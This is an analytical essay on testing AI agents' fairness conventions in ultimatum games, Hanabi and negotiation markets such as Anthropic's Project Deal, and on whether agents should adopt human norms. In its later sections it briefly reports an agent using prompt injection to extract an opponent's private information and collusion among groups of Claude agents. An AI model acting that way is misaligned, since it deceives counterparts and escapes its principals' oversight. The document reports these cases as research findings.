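Suppose an agent makes offers to 100 people. The lowest offer they will accept is 1 dollar for 30 of them, 3 dollars for another 30, 4 dollars for 25 and 5 dollars for the other 15.

| Offer | People who accept | Agent's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 2.70 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 30 | 2.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 60 | 4.20 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 85 | 5.10 | 3.40 |
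| 5 | 100 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

An agent that cares only about money should offer 4 dollars, but the advantage over an equal split is small. If 83 out of 100 people accepted that offer, rather than 85, it would earn an average of 4.98 dollars, less than the equal split. The agent would have to see about 1,800 responses to offers of 4 dollars before it could be reasonably sure that the acceptance rate is above the break-even point of 5/6. With less experience, it might well offer 5 dollars, so its offer is almost no evidence of its motive.

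Now suppose the experimenter tells the agent that all 100 people will accept 1 dollar. Offering 1 dollar earns the agent 9 dollars and offering 5 earns it 5, so an agent that had offered more only to avoid rejection will drop to 1. An agent with a strong enough preference for equality will still offer 5, and so will one that repeats a familiar answer.

An agent that follows the norm might conclude from the news that nobody refuses 1 dollar that nobody expects equal offers any more. The experimenter should therefore add that most proposers still offer 5 dollars and that most people think they should. The agent then has a reason to keep offering half, while an agent that offered half only to get deals accepted will drop to 1 dollar.

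A second change distinguishes norm-following from the other explanations. The experimenter keeps the acceptance rates in the table but says that most proposers offer 3 and that people consider this fair. An agent that follows the norm should move towards 3. A money-seeking agent should not, because offering 3 still earns only 4.20, and an agent that prefers equality has no reason to move.

### Predictions for each change

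The same approach extends to other features of the game. The table assumes that the agent begins by offering 5 out of 10.

| Change | Follows a shared norm | Prefers equality | Gives the best reply | Repeats a familiar answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone accepts 1, but most proposers still offer 5 | Stays at 5 | Stays at 5 | Drops to 1 | Stays at 5 |
| Most proposers offer 3 and people approve | Moves towards 3 | Stays at 5 | Stays at 4 or 5 | Stays at 5 |
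| The responder doesn't know the total | May drop, as some people's offers do | Stays at 5 | Drops if small offers will now succeed | Stays at 5 |
| The agent becomes the responder and gets an offer of 2 | Refuses if refusal is customary | Refuses | Accepts | Gives whichever answer it has learned |
| The options have new names or a new order | No change | No change | No change | May change |
| An unfamiliar story describes the same payoffs | Changes if the story calls for another norm | No change | Changes only if it expects different thresholds | Probably changes |
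| The partner's culture divides money by contribution | Divides by contribution | Stays at 5 | Changes if thresholds differ | Stays at 5 or follows a stereotype |
| The partner is an AI instead of a human | Changes if the norm doesn't cover AI | No change | Drops if it expects AI to accept less | Stays at 5 |

No single row is enough, and an agent may have several motives. If it drops from 5 to 3 when everyone accepts 1, it may want both money and equality. The experimenter can then vary the size of each change to see how the agent weighs money against equality.

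As a further check, the experimenter can swap the roles and compare an agent's offers with the lowest offer it accepts. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) predicts that people who give enough weight to what would happen if everyone acted as they do will not offer less than they would accept. An agent that offers 3 dollars but refuses 3 dollars fails this check. An agent that seeks only money also passes, because it accepts any offer, so the check is useful only in combination with the others.

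All these predictions assume that the agent believes what the experimenter says. The experimenter can check by asking the agent what it expects, but the question can change its behaviour. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) had groups of four language-model agents divide 10 points each between themselves and a common pot over 20 rounds. After every round, the researchers privately asked each agent what contribution was typical and what was socially acceptable. Asking raised average contributions by 0.58 points for GPT-4o-mini and by 1.39 for Mistral-7B.

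The agents' answers helped predict what they would do next. Across the four models, agents tended to move about a fifth of the way towards the contribution they had called acceptable, though GPT-4o-mini did not. But the agents saw their earlier answers when they made later choices, so the questions also acted as a reminder. An experimenter could avoid this by questioning a separate copy of the agent and keeping its answers from the copy that plays.

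### Paying the responder to refuse

A responder's motives are easier to identify if the responder gets something for refusing an offer. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested 12 small language models in ultimatum games over 100 points. Some games followed the ordinary rules, and in others a responder who refused got 40 points instead of nothing.

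A responder that imitates human behavior might refuse offers below about a third of the total, while one that maximizes its points should refuse everything below 40 in the altered version. Their responses would differ only for offers between 30 and 40. Most models never offered an amount in that range when they played against copies of themselves, so Bin Tareaf gave every responder the same series of offers, from 10 to 50.

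Only R1-Distill, the one model in the group trained to reason step by step, reliably refused offers below 40 and accepted the rest. Qwen3-8B accepted everything in both versions, even 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. Qwen3-32B had no threshold in the ordinary game. In the altered game it refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which suggests it was using a remembered human threshold.

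A responder can miss the money-maximising threshold for a better reason, however. Suppose it has the Fehr–Schmidt preferences described earlier, with a = b = 0.5, so that it dislikes being behind and being ahead equally. In the ordinary game, its threshold is 25. In the altered game, refusing puts it 40 points ahead of a proposer who gets nothing, for a utility of 40 − 0.5 × 40 = 20. Accepting s points gives it

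s − 0.5(100 − 2s) = 2s − 50,

which is more than 20 only if s is above 35. It should therefore refuse 33 and accept 37.

Qwen3-14B did almost exactly this. The highest offer it refused rose from 25 to 33, which Bin Tareaf counts as only a partial shift. A third version of the game could separate the explanations. If refusing paid 60, a responder with these preferences would accept offers above 40, one seeking money would refuse offers below 60, and one using a remembered threshold would keep it near a third.

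### The same payoffs in other words

Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, wrote 40 stories for each of seven economic decision problems, keeping the payoffs the same. They used some of the stories to fit a simple formula that predicts a model's choices from the payoffs. They then compared how well this formula and one fitted only to a new story predicted the model's choices in that new story. Their measure of the difference runs from 0, when the two formulas do equally well by any standard, to 1.

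Averaged over four models, the difference was only 0.05 for choices between lotteries, but 0.48 for the ultimatum game and 0.53 for the dictator game. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the difference in five of the seven problems but increased it by 0.09 in the ultimatum game. The models were GPT-4.1-nano, Gemma-3-12B and two versions of Llama 3.1, so newer models may be more consistent.

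The story that frames a game should often affect what counts as fair, but Dong and colleagues treat it as a detail that should not matter. People may divide a windfall equally but expect a worker to get more than an idle partner, even if both stories have the same payoff table. An agent that follows human norms ought to change its offer when people would change theirs. Testing this requires comparing the agent's offers with those of people who have read the same 40 stories, which the study did not do.

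Changing the order of the options is a cleaner test, since no fairness norm depends on which option comes first. Bin Tareaf found that most such changes had no significant effect. But swapping the order of the two actions in a repeated prisoner's dilemma lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points and Llama 3.1's by 40.

### Measuring success with a partner

An agent's motive matters less to its partner than whether the two can reach a deal. In the example with 100 people, offering 4 dollars instead of 5 changes the agent's average payoff by only 10 cents. But it lowers the share of offers that end in a deal from 100% to 85%, the average joint payoff from 10 dollars to 8.50, and the responders' average from 5 dollars to 3.40.

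The match rate with real people is the most direct measure of whether an agent can use their convention. When both sides choose from the same list, the coordination index described earlier gives the match rate between two people, which is how well the agent could be expected to do. But neither the match rate nor the joint payoff measures how the money is divided. An agent that gave away 9 of its 10 dollars would score perfectly on both, so experimenters should also report the distribution of gains.

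When many developers build agents separately, a cross-play table shows how each agent does with every other. The agents may behave differently in different roles, so *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* averages over both ways of assigning them:

J(i, j) = ½ [J(π_i¹, π_j²) + J(π_j¹, π_i²)].

Here π_i¹ is agent i's policy in the first role and π_j² is agent j's policy in the second. Suppose that in the ten-dollar game, agent A always asks for 5, agent B asks for 7 in the first role and 3 in the second, and agent C always asks for 4. The table gives each pair's average gains over the two roles, with the row agent's gain first.

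| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 5, 5 | 2.5, 1.5 | 5, 4 |
| Agent B | 1.5, 2.5 | 5, 5 | 1.5, 2 |
| Agent C | 4, 5 | 2, 1.5 | 4, 4 |

B looks as good as A in self-play, shown on the diagonal, but fails to reach a deal half the time with the other agents. B averages 5 with itself even though every one of those deals is a 7–3 split, so the experimenter needs to look at individual deals as well as averages. A row for people would show that A is the agent most likely to match someone who asks for half.

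Researchers often save effort by treating several training runs of one program as separately built agents. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested this shortcut in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* by also varying details of the program's code. Partners with different code did about as well together as partners that differed only in their random starting values. The test covered one game, Yokai, and one training method, other-play, and all the agents pursued a shared reward. It does not show how agents will do when their designers choose different fairness rules. In Stastny and colleagues' experiments, such differences sharply reduced cooperation.

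### A partner built to exploit the agent

An experimenter can measure how easily others can take advantage of an agent by freezing its policy and training a partner solely to maximise the partner's own gain. The agent's loss is what it gets from a fair partner minus what it gets from this one. A responder that accepts any positive offer will soon face offers of 1 dollar, so it loses 4. Agent A loses nothing, since no partner can get more than 5 from it. Agent C also loses nothing, because a partner trained to exploit it will ask for 6 and leave it the same 4 it gets from a fair partner. The experimenter therefore also needs to consider the partner's gain, which here is more than half the total.

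A test partner that tries to exploit the agent should have at least as much freedom as a real partner. If the agent adapts, the test should run for many rounds, so that the partner can refuse acceptable offers early to get better ones later. If the agent can read messages, the partner should be able to plead, threaten and lie about its costs. Even if this partner fails to exploit the agent, another might succeed.

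An agent that loses little to an exploiting partner can still be a poor partner. Agent A, for example, gets nothing when paired with a person who sincerely believes that they deserve 6. Stastny and colleagues argue that flexibility reduces the losses from disagreement but makes an agent easier to exploit, so the loss to an exploiting partner is informative only alongside the match rate with people.

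### Finding individual conventions in Hanabi

A low cross-play score shows that two agents' conventions differ, but it does not identify which convention failed. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) found a way to locate individual conventions in Hanabi, the cooperative card game that Hu and colleagues used to test other-play. For each card played, they calculated the exact probability that the play would fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. They then subtracted the actual failure rate. The difference, the "convention gap", is large when players succeed more often than the literal information can explain.

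If a player knows only that a card is red, playing it is risky unless both partners understand a color hint to mean "play this card now".

The researchers analysed 425 two-player games from a website whose community teaches its conventions to newcomers. They compared these with games between agents trained at five levels. Level 1 agents learned to read hints literally, and agents at each higher level learned to interpret them based on how agents one level below play. The table gives the convention gap in percentage points.

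| Situation | Level 1 | Level 5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plays | 1.6 | 21.7 | 26.2 |
| Card played right after a color hint about it | 1.0 | 40.3 | 40.9 |
| Card played right after a color hint about another card | – | 13.7 | 61.3 |

People and level-5 agents use the simple color convention almost equally, and it accounts for about three quarters of the level-5 gap. They differ mainly in their use of what the community calls a finesse, where a hint about one card signals that the partner should play a different one. When people played a card that had received no hints right after a color hint about another card, the chance of failure based on the hints' literal content was 69.6%, but only 5.7% of these plays failed. Level-5 agents rarely made such plays.

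A larger gap does not mean better play. Level-5 agents averaged 24.16 points out of 25, compared with 18.52 for the people. The gap can also arise without a convention if a partner tends to give hints about cards that are safe to play.

To measure how much the agents depended on a convention, the researchers blocked the plays that used it and compared the drop in score with the drop from blocking equally frequent plays at random. Blocking the most important category lowered the score by 0.39 points, compared with 0.27 for random blocking. Blocking the top eight categories together lowered it by 1.84 points, more than twice the sum of their separate effects (0.77). When only one category was blocked, the agents worked around it, for example by playing the same card a turn later.

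The same thing could happen in a bargaining test. If an experimenter deletes the words "equal" and "fair" from the instructions and the agent still offers half, it may be relying on the payoffs instead. The experimenter would need to remove several cues at once before concluding that none of them matters.

In bargaining, the most profitable offer could serve as the baseline, in place of a literal reading of hints. In the example with 100 people, that offer is 4 dollars, so an agent that offers 5 dollars is 1 dollar above the baseline. If everyone accepts 1 dollar, the same offer is 4 dollars above it. Comparing this gap across windfalls, earned money and hidden payoffs would show where fairness affects an agent's offers most.

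### Simulated human partners

Because tests with people are expensive, researchers often replace them with models trained to imitate human players. Fukushima and Puphal trained one such model on 1,700 human games of Hanabi. It learned the common color convention about as well as level-5 agents had. It also learned that people sometimes play a card right after a color hint about another card, or play a new card without any hints, but it did not learn when they do so. Its gap was −5.7 points in the first case, compared with 61.3 for people, and −32.0 in the second, compared with 48.8.

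One likely reason is that plays of cards without hints were rare, making up less than 2% of the training data. For a second model, which imitated level-5 agents, increasing the training data from 1,858 games to 20,000 raised the correlation between its pattern of gaps and the original agents' from 0.84 to 0.97.

The test may exaggerate what the first model had lost. That model could not play coherently with a copy of itself, so the researchers paired it with a level-5 agent, which seldom uses the finesse. Even a perfect imitation of an expert would probably misread some of that agent's hints. But the partner can't explain the whole failure, because a second imitation model paired with the same agent did much better on new cards without hints. The researchers did not test the simulated players from a widely used Hanabi benchmark, which were trained on more than 147,000 games.

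Simulated bargainers can be a poor substitute for real people even when their average answer is accurate. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports that human answers in economic games tend to form several distinct clusters, while answers from language models usually form one. The 100 people in the example need an average of 2.95 dollars to accept an offer. If 100 simulated people all needed about 3 dollars, an agent would learn to offer 3 and expect to keep 7 every time. With the real people, that offer would earn the agent an average of 4.20 dollars, less than it would earn by offering half.

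A simulation should predict people's choices in games it has not been fitted to. *General Social Agents* (2025) fits simulated people to human data from one strategic game and tests them on new variants. For fairness conventions, researchers could fit the simulation to divisions between equal players and test whether it predicts what people do when one player has a larger prize.

### Carrying human experiments over to AI groups

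Replacing participants with AI agents also forces researchers to make choices that the original experiment never required. Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, treat this as a problem of translation at four layers:

- a person's background knowledge becomes the choice of language model;
- the participant becomes an agent with a persona, a memory and a language;
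- conversation becomes a set of rules for taking turns and sharing messages;
- the laboratory procedure becomes a programmed sequence of tasks.

Researchers using the method first identify what the original experiment measured and how. They then choose a counterpart at each layer, justify the choice, and vary it to see whether the result holds. These steps are meant to expose what Deck and colleagues call "translation hacking", in which researchers adjust their choices until they get the result they want.

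They applied the method to an experiment by Frohlich and Oppenheimer in which groups of five students tried to agree on a rule for distributing income before learning their own place in the distribution. Most groups chose the rule that maximised average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum (23 of 34 human groups and 29 of 33 AI groups). Seven human groups and three AI groups failed to agree.

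This looks like a close match, but the results varied with the model and the language of the personas. With Chinese language models, only 15 of 33 groups chose the most popular rule, and 14 chose to maximize the lowest income. With American models, 21 groups chose the most popular rule and 4 chose to maximize the lowest income. With personas in English, 30 of 34 groups chose the most popular rule, compared with 17 with personas in Spanish, where 15 groups failed to agree.

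The students also played for real money, while the agents' payoffs were symbolic. And agreement within an AI group doesn't show that the agents could agree with people. Testing that would require mixed groups, which would also show whether the people or the agents gave way.

### Sample size and memorised answers

A large number of trials can give a false sense of precision. Corazzini and colleagues ran each ultimatum game 100 times with Gemma-7B, which gives a good estimate of how the model responds to one set of instructions but does not show how it would respond to others. Forty stories with a few trials each are a better test of whether an agent behaves consistently across stories than one story with thousands of trials. A third of Deck's AI groups used a setting that removes randomness from the model's choice of words, so they may have been less independent of each other than 11 human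 groups would be.

Tests with people need large samples when the effect is small. Suppose 76% of people match an agent under one set of instructions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50% under another set, an experimenter needs about 50 people per set. Detecting a fall to 70% requires about 850 per set.

A model that appears to follow a fairness convention may be reproducing experiments from its training data, and running more trials won't reveal whether it is. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) argues that conventions in groups of language models may arise this way. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) raises a similar doubt about the ultimatum game. Most of the models it covers refused more unfair offers when sad or disgusted, as people do, but they may have learned to do so from published descriptions of that effect.

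Looking for signs that a model remembers an experiment is unreliable. *Machine Spirits* (2026) searched 1,800 explanations by OpenAI's o3 for words that might show it knew the market experiment it was playing. "Laboratory" appeared 311 times, but o3 used it while working out how to earn more, not to cite earlier results. Bin Tareaf found that whether a model could name an experiment did not predict how it behaved.

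Changing the game is more informative. In one of Bin Tareaf's tests, 24 agents met in pairs and tried to choose the same name from a list of ten. Several models matched from the first meeting, always on the first name in the list. When each agent saw the names in a different order, those models still settled on a shared name, but took 75 to 129 meetings, compared with at most 50 before. They took longer because they had been using the order of the list as a shortcut.

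*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) tests models on payoff tables with newly generated numbers, which they can't have memorised. It checks that a model's strategy stays the same when the options change order or a constant is added to the payoffs. Adding a constant is a better test of equilibrium calculations than of fairness, because giving one player an extra 5 dollars in every outcome can change what people consider a fair division.

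### Small stakes and real negotiations

Testing an AI agent costs the experimenter the same whether it plays for 10 dollars or 10 million, because the stakes are only a number in its instructions. People's thresholds are harder to measure at high stakes, and the experiment in northeast India suggests that they fall as the stakes rise. Suppose that with 10,000 dollars to divide, the 25 people who needed 40% would accept 30%. An offer of 30% would then succeed 85% of the time and earn the proposer 5,950 dollars on average, compared with 5,000 for an equal split. A money-seeking agent that offered half in the small game would have a reason to offer less in this one, so its equal offers in the laboratory would not predict what it does in a large negotiation.

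Real negotiations also involve counteroffers, promises and other possible partners. People's priorities differed between the silent and open versions of the disc game, and an agent's may too. Before using an agent in such negotiations, a developer could write down what each of the four explanations predicts, then run a trial in which people bargain with the agent over money they will keep. If the agent offers less to customers who have no other seller, even though they expect the usual split, it is probably responding to what they will accept rather than to the norm.

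## Whether AI agents should adopt human fairness conventions

An agent that charges more to customers who have no other seller may be doing what its principal wants. If it kept to the usual human split, the principal would earn less from those customers but might reach more deals with others. Whether the agent should follow the human convention depends on how these effects compare and on how its behaviour affects everyone else.

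### Three arguments for adoption

The most direct argument is that shared conventions prevent failed deals. It has four premises:

1. Parties who divide gains by different rules often fail to agree.
2. People already share a rule for the situation at hand.
3. An agent can work out what that rule is and follow it.
4. People apply the same rule to an agent as to another person.

Stastny's simulations and the mixed pairs in Jackson and Xing's experiment support the first premise well. The second is safe when two people in identical positions divide ten dollars, but much less safe when one of them has a larger prize or did more of the work. Results for the third are mixed, since language models often choose different focal points from people. The fourth is doubtful because of the machine penalty.

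Another argument for adopting these conventions is that people could then predict what an agent will do. A tenant who knows that the landlord's agent always splits repair costs equally doesn't have to prepare for a negotiation. *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (Centre for Human Progress, 2026) presents this as a hypothesis, saying that agents that reason about norms as humans do "may be easier" to predict and trust. There is reason for caution, because the same page cites a finding that four leading models changed their moral judgments in up to 22% of cases when the same considerations came in a different order.

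The third argument is that if agents take all they can get, people may stop sharing with each other too. This would require agents to bargain harder than people do, which now seems realistic. *PieArena* (2026) found that the leading language models negotiate business-school cases at the level of MBA students. It would also require people to share only as long as they think enough others do, as the dictators in Bicchieri and Xiao's dictator-game experiment did. Suppose 80% of people share fairly, and each continues only if at least 60% of the bargainers they meet do the same. If greedy agents replace 30% of the bargainers, the proportion who share fairly falls to 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%, and the norm collapses.

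But this happens only if people count agents among the "others" whose behaviour matters. Someone might think a greedy program has no more bearing on how people should treat each other than a slot machine does. The closest evidence so far is that Atella-Suri and Kube's participants lowered their own effort when others might have been using AI, but nobody has shown that greedy agents make people greedier with each other.

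### What an agent owes its principal

The most obvious objection to adopting human fairness conventions is that an agent works for somebody. If a buyer would pay 300 dollars for a sofa and the seller would take 200, a seller's agent that splits the difference at 250 when it could have got 290 has given away 40 dollars of the seller's money.

Two experiments by the AI company Anthropic suggest how much an agent gives up by being gentler. In *Project Deal* (2026), agents running on Anthropic's Claude models bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees in December 2025. Each employee had a budget of $100 and described their wishes to Claude in a short interview, after which nobody could intervene. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the market whose deals the employees actually carried out.

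Some employees had asked for hard bargaining and others for friendliness. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named higher asking prices in their interviews, which explained almost all of the difference.

The choice of model mattered more. Anthropic ran three more copies of the market, and in two of the four, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, each about an eighth of the average price. People did not notice the difference, rating Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06 on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides.

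Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested instructions more directly. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, reports that 201 employees took part. Half of the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half also had to make sure that everyone got a book they liked. Ruthlessness improved the result by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while upgrading from Haiku to Opus improved it by about six times as much.

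According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), some cooperative agents knowingly accepted books that their principals ranked lower so that nobody would go home without one. But Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. An agent's ranking of two books matched its principal's 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Principals in this market had more to gain from longer interviews than from agents that bargained harder.

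A book swap is a favourable case for fairness, though, because tastes differ and a good trade can please both sides, whereas haggling over the price of a sofa only moves money between them. Neither experiment tested an agent that followed a particular fairness rule, and 69 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit from aggression.

Concessions look more disadvantageous in simulated price negotiations. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 of these at Yale for *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. Five models from 2025 played buyer and seller in all 25 combinations, over the same 600 listings. Each side had a secret limit, and in 400 of the listings there was a price that both could accept. The most successful model, which opened far above its cost and then made measured concessions over several rounds, got the largest share of the gains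 and the most deals. The most accommodating buyer got the smallest share and the fewest deals, despite its concessions.

This does not show that fairness costs money. An agent can insist on 50% as firmly as another insists on 80%, and an agent that concedes quickly is not following a fairness rule. The instructions also recommended ambitious opening offers to every model, and no people took part, though people might have resented such offers. With only five models, other differences between them could explain the ranking.

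Tone is separate from price. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which people wrote instructions for agents that then took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. Colliander reports that warm agents did better than cold and ruthless ones. The two results are compatible if the best agent is warm in tone but firm about its limit.

Human representatives have long had to combine loyalty with restraint. The Financial Times reported in October 2026 that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers press a client's case while respecting a reasonable outcome. The report cited two people familiar with the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment. Colliander writes that the company has also considered having users sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Other open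 questions are how often an agent should check with its principal and how suspicious it should be of other agents.

Much of the objection would go away if the principal signed a mandate agreeing that the agent will not press for more than an ordinary share, because the principal then couldn't complain when the agent stopped there. One participant in Project Deal wanted this because the other traders were colleagues. But a principal selling to strangers has less reason to agree, and the other side most needs protection in those deals.

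### When the other side knows the agent is fair

A convention can also be easy to manipulate. In one market of Project Deal, a seller's agent asked for about 75 dollars for a worn folding bike. The buyer's agent, which had already said it could spend up to 100, proposed 55. The seller's agent suggested splitting the difference, and they settled on 65. In another copy of the market, a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for 38.

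Splitting the difference is a familiar human custom, but it divides the distance between two offers, not the gain from the deal. If the seller's agent had opened at 95 and the buyer's agent had still answered 55, splitting the difference would have given 75. Anyone who knows that an agent always splits the difference will open with an extreme price.

Dividing the actual gain equally would avoid this, but an agent rarely knows the other side's limit, and a buyer can gain by understating their own, as in the used-car example. Agents may also leak private information. In Vaccaro's competition, one agent tried to extract it from its opponent by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a message so that the other model follows them.

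The best reply is that a fairness convention includes refusing unfair offers. A commitment to refuse makes an agent harder to exploit, and Yudkowsky's probabilistic rule limits how much the agent loses by refusing. Bergemann's accommodating buyers had no such commitment. But refusal protects an agent only against demands it can recognise as unfair, so it works better against greedy offers than deceptive ones. Some agents can't yet stick to even a simple limit. In an example from Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an agent whose user hoped to spend 500 dollars on an iPhone agreed to pay 900.

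### Whose norms, and which of them

Fairness norms vary between societies, so telling agents to follow human norms doesn't specify whose norms to follow. The Centre for Human Progress cites a comparison of 15 populations, from Hadza foragers to wage workers in rural Missouri, in which people in larger communities were more willing to pay to punish unfair offers. A company that sells in many countries would have to choose a norm for each country or impose one on all of them.

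Even if a developer doesn't choose a fairness norm, training leaves the model with some habit. Agents also form conventions among themselves. In *Who governs the swarm?* (2026), the physicist Andrea Baronchelli describes an experiment in which language models earned rewards for picking the same name as their partner. The group could develop a strong preference for one name even when no single agent had it. Baronchelli worries that principals authorise each bargain but not the terms that come to prevail across thousands of them. If a developer publishes a norm, people can at least object to it.

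An agent can follow a fairness custom that both sides share. If they don't share one, it can state its rule at the start and ask whether the other side accepts it. This reveals the disagreement but doesn't settle who should concede.

Some shared customs should not be followed. The sanctions that sustain cooperation can sustain harmful practices just as well, and evolutionary models produce stable conventions in which one group always gets less. Suppose members of a favoured group demand 70 of every 100 dollars and everyone else settles for 30. If an agent for someone in the second group asks for 50, the demands total more than 100 dollars and that person gets nothing instead of 30. An agent for someone in the favoured group can ask for 50, but this costs its principal 20 dollars, which the principal may not want to give up.

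Many agents together could change an unequal convention, though one agent can't. As in the earlier example of buyers and sellers, a favoured player does better to settle for 50 once more than about 29% of the other side asks for 50. A developer whose agents made up 30% of the disadvantaged group could therefore move the whole population towards equal division, after a period of failed deals. This works only if the favoured players can't tell agents from people. If they can, they will settle for 50 with the agents and keep demanding 70 from everyone else.

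A company with that much influence could also tip a population towards a worse convention, so the reply to the objection about unjust norms is only partly reassuring. Agents need not copy every custom, but someone has to decide which ones to resist. The Centre for Human Progress plans to judge the norms agents adopt against explicit standards of fairness, such as whether everyone affected could agree to them.

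### Lotteries, commitments and disclosure

Human fairness customs suit people, who can't inspect each other's reasoning and may refuse to honour a coin toss they have lost. AI agents may have better options when dealing with each other. Suppose two companies' agents want the same delivery slot, which is worth 100 dollars to each company and can't be divided. Under the human custom of first come, first served, the slot would go to whichever company had the faster connection. A program that both agents can inspect could instead draw a random number and book the slot for the winner, giving each company an expected value of 50 dollars.

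*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers auctions as a way for agents to allocate resources fairly. An auction gives the resource to whoever values it most, insofar as bids reflect value. If one principal is much richer than another, bids may reflect wealth instead, so the designer would also have to decide how much money each agent can bid.

Disclosure is harder. Two agents could send their principals' limits to a neutral program, which would set the price halfway between them. If the buyer would pay 60 dollars and the seller would take 40, honest reports lead to a price of 50. But each side can improve the price by shading its report. In a classic model by Chatterjee and Samuelson, limits of every size from 0 to 100 are equally likely, and there is an equilibrium in which

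- a buyer with limit b reports (2/3)b + 8.33;
- a seller with limit s reports (2/3)s + 25.

The buyer then reports 48.33 and the seller 51.67, so they miss a deal that would have gained them 20 dollars. In this equilibrium, they trade only if the buyer's limit is at least 25 dollars above the seller's. They make 56% of the worthwhile deals but collect 84% of the possible gains, because the deals they miss are the ones with smaller gains.

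Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining procedure can guarantee every deal that would benefit both parties if they can walk away, get no outside subsidy and keep private the worst terms they would accept. AI agents might not need to keep these limits private, because an auditor could check that an agent passes on exactly the limit its principal gave it. Nobody can check this about a human negotiator. But the principal could still give the agent a false limit.

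The objection therefore applies mainly to agents that can verify each other's behaviour, and only weakly to interactions that involve a person. Even between agents, someone has to choose between a lottery, an auction and a split. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports both coordination failures and collusion in groups of Claude agents, which is a reason not to leave that choice to the agents.

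### Agreeing on rules during development

Stefan Torges argues in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that developers should make their systems' bargaining rules compatible before deployment. He is concerned with powerful systems whose failure to agree could be as disastrous as a war. Greater intelligence would not necessarily help, because two agents with different rules would first have to agree on which rule to use. Each rule favours one of them, so they would have to bargain over that choice, and then over how to settle that bargain, and so on.

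Developers don't yet know which rule will favour them, an advantage their systems may lack. In the lopsided concert game, the players get 4 and 1 at Bach, or 2 each at Stravinsky. A developer that thinks its agents are equally likely to be in either role expects (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 from the rule that maximises the sum, and 2 from the rule that equalises payoffs. If both developers think this, both prefer the first rule. But a developer that expects its agents to have the worse role 90% of the time expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 from the first rule, and will insist on equal payoffs.

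Torges's argument applies best to situations that nobody can yet foresee. In ordinary commerce, the roles are often already clear. For example, a company that builds agents for retailers knows that its agents will be selling.

The developers would also find it hard to write a rule directly into a trained model. Torges suggests that they could instead agree on features of training, such as the rewards and the practice partners, or build one joint system. Either way, they must choose among agreements that favour different developers. If one developer is clearly ahead, the others can adapt to its choice. In a close race, each may commit before seeing what the others do. If they release new versions repeatedly, each has a reason to hold out for the rule it prefers. Torges concludes that agreement is possible but far from guaranteed.

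### Four positions in three settings

An agent could always follow local human norms, or follow them by default and adapt when they don't fit. It could also apply rules that developers have agreed on, or bargain only for its principal, within the law. The table includes a judgement of each position.

| Position | One-off sale to a person | Long working relationship | Two companies' agents |
|---|---|---|---|
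| Local norms | Good where both sides know the norm | Good at first, then too rigid | Useful where the trade has a custom |
| Local norms, then adapt | Best, with limits on adapting | Best | A reasonable fallback |
| Developers' common rules | Can prevent abuses, but buyers may not know them | Useful in disputes | Best, if agents can verify compliance |
| Principal only | Worst for people who bargain badly | Often costs the principal money | Defensible in ordinary trade, dangerous when failure is catastrophic |

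In a one-off sale, an agent can adapt to the buyer's standard of fairness or to how much the buyer will pay. If it learns that the buyer judges fairness by the usual market price and not by an equal division of the gain, using that standard makes a deal more likely. It may also learn that the buyer is in a hurry and would pay almost anything, and set its price accordingly. Bergemann and colleagues describe the most successful selling strategy in their simulations as a form of price discrimination, in which buyers pay different prices depending on how well they resist. An agent that adapts in this second way has stopped following the norm and is bargaining only for its principal.

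The usual defence of such bargaining, that nobody has to accept a bad deal, depends on people being able to recognise one, and the participants in Project Deal could not. The law may not protect them either. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that legal frameworks for AI models that make deals on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet", so requiring agents to stay "within the law" may rule out very little. The case for an agent favouring its principal is stronger when the other person also has a capable agent, but access to good agents is likely to be unequal.

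In a long relationship, the principal's own interest limits how much the agent should take. Suppose a supplier and a customer gain 100 dollars from working together each month. If they split it equally, the customer has a 5% chance of leaving after any given month, so the relationship lasts 20 months on average and earns the supplier 1,000 dollars. If the supplier's agent looks only at this month's price and takes 70 dollars a month instead, the supplier will earn less than 1,000 dollars on average if the chance of leaving rises above 7%.

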